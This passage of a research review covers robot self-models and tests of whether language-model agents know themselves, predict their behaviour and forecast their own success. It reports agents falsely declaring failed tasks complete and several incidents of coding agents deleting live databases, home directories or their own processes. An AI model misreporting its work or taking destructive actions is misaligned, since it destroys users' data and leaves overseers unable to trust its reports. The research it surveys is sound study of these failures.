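$$J = \frac{\text{Cov}(\delta x, \delta u)}{\text{Var}(\delta u)}$$

For the gripper, this gives 10 mm per degree. The forklift may move much further, but its movements are unrelated to which way the motor turned, so its estimate approaches zero as the data accumulate.

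However, things that respond to a command aren't always part of the body. A crate in the gripper moves with the arm, so it gets a similar estimate, as does a driver who steps back whenever the arm reaches out. The cabinet stays still whatever the robot commands, so by this test the computer that runs the robot's program is part of the background.

### Predicting body and surroundings together

Other systems have no separate body model. They learn to predict camera images, in which the robot's arm appears along with everything else. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic task as predicting the next state from the present state and an action. When the states are camera images, the network trains on recorded images and commands. It predicts the image that follows each command, and training reduces the difference between the predicted image and the recorded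 one.

*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists UniSim and Ctrl-World among the learned worlds in which an agent can practise with a modelled body. It also describes world-action models, which predict the video and the robot's actions. A model that takes the action as an input is an environment model in the sense of Baltieri and colleagues, while a world-action model is closer to their joint model of agent and environment.

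An action-conditioned model can separate the robot's effects from other changes by making two predictions from the same image. Suppose the model predicts the next second once with the command "reach left" and once with "stay still". A forklift moves forward two metres in both predictions, but the robot's arm and the crate it pushes move only in the first. The difference between the predictions shows what the robot would move by reaching left.

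This works only if the model has learned what the command itself does. If the people who recorded the training data always made the arm reach left when a forklift approached, the model might predict a forklift whenever it receives the command to reach left. Chu and colleagues therefore count sensitivity to interventions among the abilities that distinguish a world model from a generator of plausible video.

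A self-model can also produce realistic images while getting the body's mechanics wrong. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) compared two models of a simulated seven-jointed arm that differed only in where they placed the joint axes. The first had learned the axes from images and the second from measured positions of the gripper. Their image scores were almost the same, but the first model's predictions of the gripper's position were off by 34.2 mm on average, and the second's by 2.5 mm. When the test images had a black background instead of a white one, the first model got the better image score. A robot that checks its self-model only against camera images could therefore miss an error large enough to make it drop a crate.

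### Choosing a model and deciding when to relearn it

A learned model isn't always better than the manufacturer's. On a real six-jointed arm, Chen and Tan's model predicted the gripper's position with a median error of 6.4 mm, against 11.7 mm for a calibrated version of the standard model. But when the arm reached for targets without feedback, the standard model did better, with a median error of 4.8 mm against 6.0 mm on the 12 targets that both models could handle. For an undamaged arm with good drawings, the built-in model is a reasonable choice. Learning is more useful when the body is soft, worn or damaged. The two approaches can also be combined, as in Chen and Tan's model, which learns the axes but has the connections between joints built in.

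A separate body model is easier to inspect than a single model of the body and its surroundings, and the robot can reuse it in a new warehouse. But the single model can also learn what happens when the body touches its surroundings, which a separate body model leaves out. The Jacobian controller, for instance, does not account for contact, and it assumes the robot moves slowly enough to settle after each command.

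A damaged robot may also get worse while it collects data for relearning. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, reduced this risk for a soft wrist that senses forces from how six flexible lattice tubes bend. They first recorded about six hours of data from intact, cut and burned tubes, and trained a network to predict the forces for different kinds of damage. After new damage, the system finds the weighted combination of 30 stored damage patterns that best fits 60 seconds of new measurements. The fitting takes 4.5 seconds and doesn't require retraining the network.

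Before the damage, a robot arm using the wrist to follow a curved surface stayed in contact for 85% of the path. With one tube burned and another cut, it lost contact and failed, but after adaptation it returned to 85%, averaged over three trials. The wrist also has to adapt after repairs, because gluing a cut tube left its stiffness about 9% different from the original.

Avtges and colleagues contrast self-modelling with methods that adjust the controller directly. Those methods can work very well for a well-defined task, but they don't produce a model that the robot could use for sensing or for other tasks.

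Chu and colleagues would revise a model only when its predictions fail systematically and replanning doesn't help. A robot that misses one crate should look again and retry, but if it misses every crate by 8 cm in the same direction, it should suspect its self-model.

In *Know Your Body*, Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply stricter rules to a robot controlled by a vision-language model, a general-purpose network trained on images and text. Their system stores lasting facts about the body, such as the length of the fingers, separately from temporary ones, such as how the robot is holding a pen. If the pen slips, the system updates only the temporary record. It changes a lasting fact only between tasks, and only after checking the proposed value on independent data.

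Correcting the body model can also change what the robot should conclude from past experience. Suppose the robot has learned that a crate doesn't move when the robot stops its fingertip 6 mm away. It then discovers that its finger is 4 mm longer than the model specified. The crate still didn't move, but the gap was actually 2 mm. The system recalculates every rule that relied on the old length and doesn't use a recalculated rule until it passes a new test.

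With this system, the robot completed 12 of 16 trials at placing, pushing, writing and pouring, compared with 4 of 16 when the same vision-language model controlled it through standard software. Each task had only four trials. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the body model contributed. The researchers switched off learning between trials, so the comparison did not test the rules for revision.

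### What the models leave out

Each of these models represents some part of the robot, but none includes the program that uses the model to choose actions.

| Self-model | What it represents | What chooses the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot of 2006 | Arrangement and size of the limbs | A search for gaits |
| Chen and colleagues | Space the body fills in each pose | A motion planner |
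| Li and colleagues | How each point responds to commands | A program that searches for the best command |
| Avtges and colleagues | Forces on a wrist, including a damaged one | A feedback loop that moves the arm |
| Lou and colleagues | Fingers, held tools, camera views and reachable poses | A vision-language model with fixed weights |

None of the five self-models represents the computer that runs it. Such a model could predict the position of the warehouse robot's arm to the millimetre and still not help in the Heating Up game, because it doesn't include the processor that could get hot. None of them predicts how later training will change it. The 2006 robot came closest, since it chose movements by how well they would distinguish between its candidate models of its body. But it compared only what those bodies would do, and had no model of the program making the comparison.

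Some researchers have studied self-models that cover more than the body. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* discusses robots that carry a simulation of themselves and their surroundings, and use it to predict what an action would do. Such a simulation could include a copy of the controller, although a copy that ran its own simulation would raise the problem of Royce's map again. *Functional Self-Awareness and Metacontrol for Underwater Robot Autonomy* describes an approach intended to keep a robot on its mission after a fault by reconfiguring its architecture. Evarts reports that Lipson and Kwiatkowski were also exploring in 2019 whether robots could model their own minds.

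Dong and colleagues count the model that makes decisions, its supporting software and the body as parts of the agent, and they review systems that improve one or more of these parts. This description is for engineers, and a robot can fit it without having any such description of itself.

If an engineer marked the cabinet as an obstacle in the warehouse robot's body model, the motion planner would still keep the arm away from it. But the planner would treat the cabinet like a shelf, because the model doesn't include how damage to the cabinet would affect the robot's ability to plan its next movement.

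## Testing whether trained neural agents have these problems

Suppose the owner replaces the warehouse robot's motion planner with a large language model, a neural network trained first to continue text and then, with rewards, to carry out tasks. Its training text describes servers, power cables and AI systems, so when asked, it can say that crushing the cabinet would stop the program controlling the arm. But it might not use that fact when it chooses a command.

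### The dispute

V_V's argument that a clever learner will come to model itself fits language models well, because their training text is full of agents and computers, and their own past actions are part of the record they continue. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* accordingly describes current foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind most AI agents, as joint predictors of actions and percepts, and offers its own idealized agents as a theoretical model of them. But it notes that developers usually treat the predictive network as a starting point and then train it on rewards from past attempts, so the finished agent may not plan with its predictions at all.

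In their 2026 review, Zhang and colleagues take the opposing view. They find only "quasi-introspection" in current models, meaning partial self-monitoring without full access to the underlying system. They also point out that in self-improvement loops, where models revise their own answers, the gains tend to level off after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revisions often make the reasoning worse.

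Wyeth's position has changed. In 2025 he argued that a machine approximating AIXI would learn the side effects of its own computations if it controlled them. In July 2026 he helped announce AIXI Labs, a safety organization that expects long-horizon agents that keep learning to converge on some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. One open question in the announcement is how to model embedded agents "reasoning about themselves as they improve". In a footnote, Wyeth admits that his earlier model of what language models can't do has mostly made bad predictions.

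A commenter on the announcement doubts that the theory describes real systems. AIXI maximizes a reward over its whole history, while developers use rewards in short episodes as a signal of what they want. If the commenter is right, a proof about AIXI's blind spots might not apply to a trained network. Someone replying on behalf of the organization called language models the best known approximation of AIXI.

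Both sides can accept that current agents do well in familiar cases. They disagree about what happens when someone changes, copies or upgrades an agent. Four tests bear on this:

1. Run the model on a machine with a randomly chosen name and memory limit. Ask what it is, which process runs it and what that process may use.
2. Ask how often it will behave in a certain way, measure the behavior, and check whether other models predict it equally well.
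3. Ask for its probability of success before, during and after a task.
4. On a disposable machine, give it a maintenance job that a careless agent would finish by stopping its own process or deleting files it needs.

### What it is and where it runs

*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels. A system at the first level can identify itself as an AI, and one at the second can tell settings apart, such as a test from real use. The higher levels cover understanding its own training, reasoning about how its outputs affect its future, and predicting its own behavior. The paper rates frontier models as robust at the first level and emerging at the second, based on two studies from 2024, so the rating is weak evidence about today's models.

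The first level is also easy to pass, because a model can repeat information from its training or instructions. Knowing which machine its commands will reach is harder. Fortune (2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website from a new laptop. Because of a small setup mistake, the software misidentified which systems were real and which were safe to delete. It erased the live site, including a database with years of course material, which Grigorev later recovered. The agent could surely have said that it was Claude, but it was wrong about where its actions would take effect.

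### Predicting its own behavior

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behavior and a second model to predict the first. The first predicted its own behavior better than the second did, which they took as evidence that it had privileged access to itself. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reviews a later objection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which is that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and every model is most similar to itself. Lindsey concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but that this doesn't show that they observe their own processing.

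Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. In one task, models predicted a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of their own response to a prompt, and scored between 38% and 60%. In another, they predicted which option they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). GPT-5.2's immediate prediction of its reasoned choice was closer to that choice than its immediate answer to the dilemma was.

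Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they behave in certain ways. They ran nine evaluations on twelve models, counting three frontier models twice because they tested them with and without reasoning. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, separately for each school or university subject. They then asked the model to predict those rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relationship.

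| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own measured record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
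| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's answers about itself correlated only slightly more strongly with its own behavior (0.27) than with other models' behavior (0.25). Similarity between the models doesn't explain this, because in some of the evaluations most of the reliable variation was specific to each model. On four of the evaluations, they compared frontier models with smaller ones and found no clear improvement in self-prediction, though they couldn't rule out a small one. The one consistent effect of the word "you" was that models put their own rate of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general.

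The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a network may represent its next response while it processes the prompt, whereas no single run of the network represents how often it behaves a certain way across hundreds of situations. For the warehouse robot, this is the difference between predicting its next turn and knowing that it often takes corners too fast.

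Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behavior. The models got better at predicting the recorded behavior, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before training. Nothing in the training corrected this mismatch, which is the most direct evidence here for the worry about changing agents. The improvement also didn't carry over broadly to other behaviors.

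### Forecasting its own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A second instance of each model then estimated the chance that the first instance's work was correct. It could read the code but couldn't run any tests.

| Model | Average forecast after reading the finished work | Actual success rate |
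|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Errors of this size would ruin a plan. Suppose an agent gains a point for each success and loses one for each failure. If it forecasts a 73% success rate but succeeds only 35% of the time, it will expect to gain 0.46 points per task and will instead lose an average of 0.30.

The forecasts also barely distinguished successes from failures. Given a random success and a random failure, a forecaster that guesses would give the success the higher number half the time. These models did so 51% to 58% of the time after reading the finished work, and 53% to 64% of the time before it began. Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way into a task to 17% three-quarters of the way in, and it fell slightly more on the tasks that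 succeeded. Telling the forecaster to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

Newer agents still report success when they have failed. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), which tests agents that work across several devices, 58% of failed runs ended with the agent declaring the task complete. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a November study of long programming projects, found that agents reported 52% of failed steps as complete without naming any problem. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1's own type checker flagged 11 methods, which the agent judged acceptable. Many agents stopped when their own tests passed, but those tests contained the same misreading of the instructions as the code. In successful runs of the same steps, agents tended to check their work against something independent.

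These studies count false reports of completion, so they don't show whether newer models give better probabilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that many models stayed overconfident as they saw their own successes and failures, but Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident and made better choices about which tasks to attempt.

### Agents that stop themselves

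Coding agents sometimes destroy their own process, as the anvil argument predicted AIXI would. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, asked agents to write software for analyzing the movements of flies. In 2 of 27 trials, Claude Code ended its own session while trying to stop another program. It used `pkill`, which stops every process matching a pattern. The command that had started Claude Code contained the task instructions, which named the scripts, so a search for a script's name also matched Claude Code's own process.

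The mistake resembles Perry's in the supermarket. The agent tried to stop "the processes that mention this script" without noticing that it was one of them. Nothing suggests that it made the error the anvil argument describes, which would be expecting to go on working after its process ended. Human programmers make the same slip with `pkill`. Horstmann and colleagues class the agent's mistake as a failure of the framework that connects the model to the computer. It is best understood as an ordinary mistake about a search pattern, combined with the agent's failure to locate itself among the results.

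The accident can also be hard to learn from. In another coding tool, an agent stopped every recent process of two common kinds, including the one running it. Afterwards it received only a notice that a tool had been interrupted. It had already made the same mistake on an earlier turn.

Other well-known accidents have less to do with the agent itself.

- In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model that found its commands hanging and tried to kill every process it had permission to kill. According to Schmalbach, in *An OpenAI Model Tried `kill -9 -1` When Its Shell Hung*, the command timed out and nothing stopped. The model chose a remedy far broader than the problem. The account doesn't establish whether its own process was at risk.
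- GPT-5.6 deleted some users' home directories, which hold personal files and many programs' settings. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who explains that the model was trying to redefine the home directory as a temporary one and deleted the real one by mistake. This usually happened when users had given the model full access without protections. An agent could make this error with any directory, so it doesn't point to a missing self-model.
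- An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the database and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes this to a misinterpreted task. The harm fell on the company and its customers, while the agent's own process was unaffected.

Designers mostly use instructions to keep agents from stopping themselves. *CodeScout* (2026) reprints the standard prompt of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The prompt warns against stopping processes by general keywords and recommends finding the exact process number first. This helps with `pkill` but doesn't cover every other way an agent might stop itself.

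A tester can learn more than these accident reports reveal. *AuthorityLens* (2026) includes a suitable task, in which an agent must stop exactly two worker processes that match a pattern while sparing its shell and an observing program. The tester could add the agent's own process to the matches, then pause before the command runs and ask which process is running the agent. If the agent can't find out, it lacks the relevant self-knowledge, but if it answers correctly and still stops itself, it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, report a similar gap in MIRROR, a study of sixteen models from eight laboratories, in which models could have signals about their own reliability and still fail to act on them.

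### Passing without a self-model

A model can pass parts of these tests by reciting facts. Blandfort and Pawar think that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text and repeat it when asked about themselves. The picture is often accurate, because assistants have a lot in common. But it is wrong where a model differs from the rest, and a newly modified model may differ in ways that no text describes.

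Tests can also contain shortcuts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines several introspection experiments and finds that a simple formula applied to the encoded question, before the network processes it, predicts the answers as well as the model does, so the wording of the question is enough to predict the answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found another shortcut with a small model doing simulated household tasks. Most of the model's apparent self-knowledge was knowledge of which tasks are hard. Its stated confidence ranked success above failure 88% of the time between different tasks, but 65% of the time between attempts at the same task. Counting the steps taken so far achieved 75% on the same-task comparison.

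Training may also improve a model's self-reports without making it introspect. Naphade and colleagues trained a small model to begin its responses to certain prompts with arbitrary words. It then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question absent from its training. They present this as introspection that arises without special training, but the model may only have learned to associate each prompt with a word. *Can LLMs Introspect?* raises the same doubt about models that correctly report preferences they acquired in training, because these models may be retrieving a stored fact about themselves.

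The best protection against all three is to change something that the training text can't describe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such an experiment by Lindsey, who added the pattern of activity for a concept, such as writing in capitals, to a model's internal state. In at least some trials, the model named the added concept when asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The overview still describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

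Similar changes could test the cases on which the two sides disagree. *Quine* (2026) describes an agent that restarts itself when its working memory is nearly full. The restart clears the conversation but keeps the agent's process number and open files. Before a restart, a tester could ask the agent what it will still know and be able to do afterward, then compare its answer with what happens. For an upgrade, the agent would forecast its own success rates after developers retrain it, and another model would make the same forecast from the same information. Even accurate forecasts would be evidence of special self-knowledge only if they were better than the other model's.
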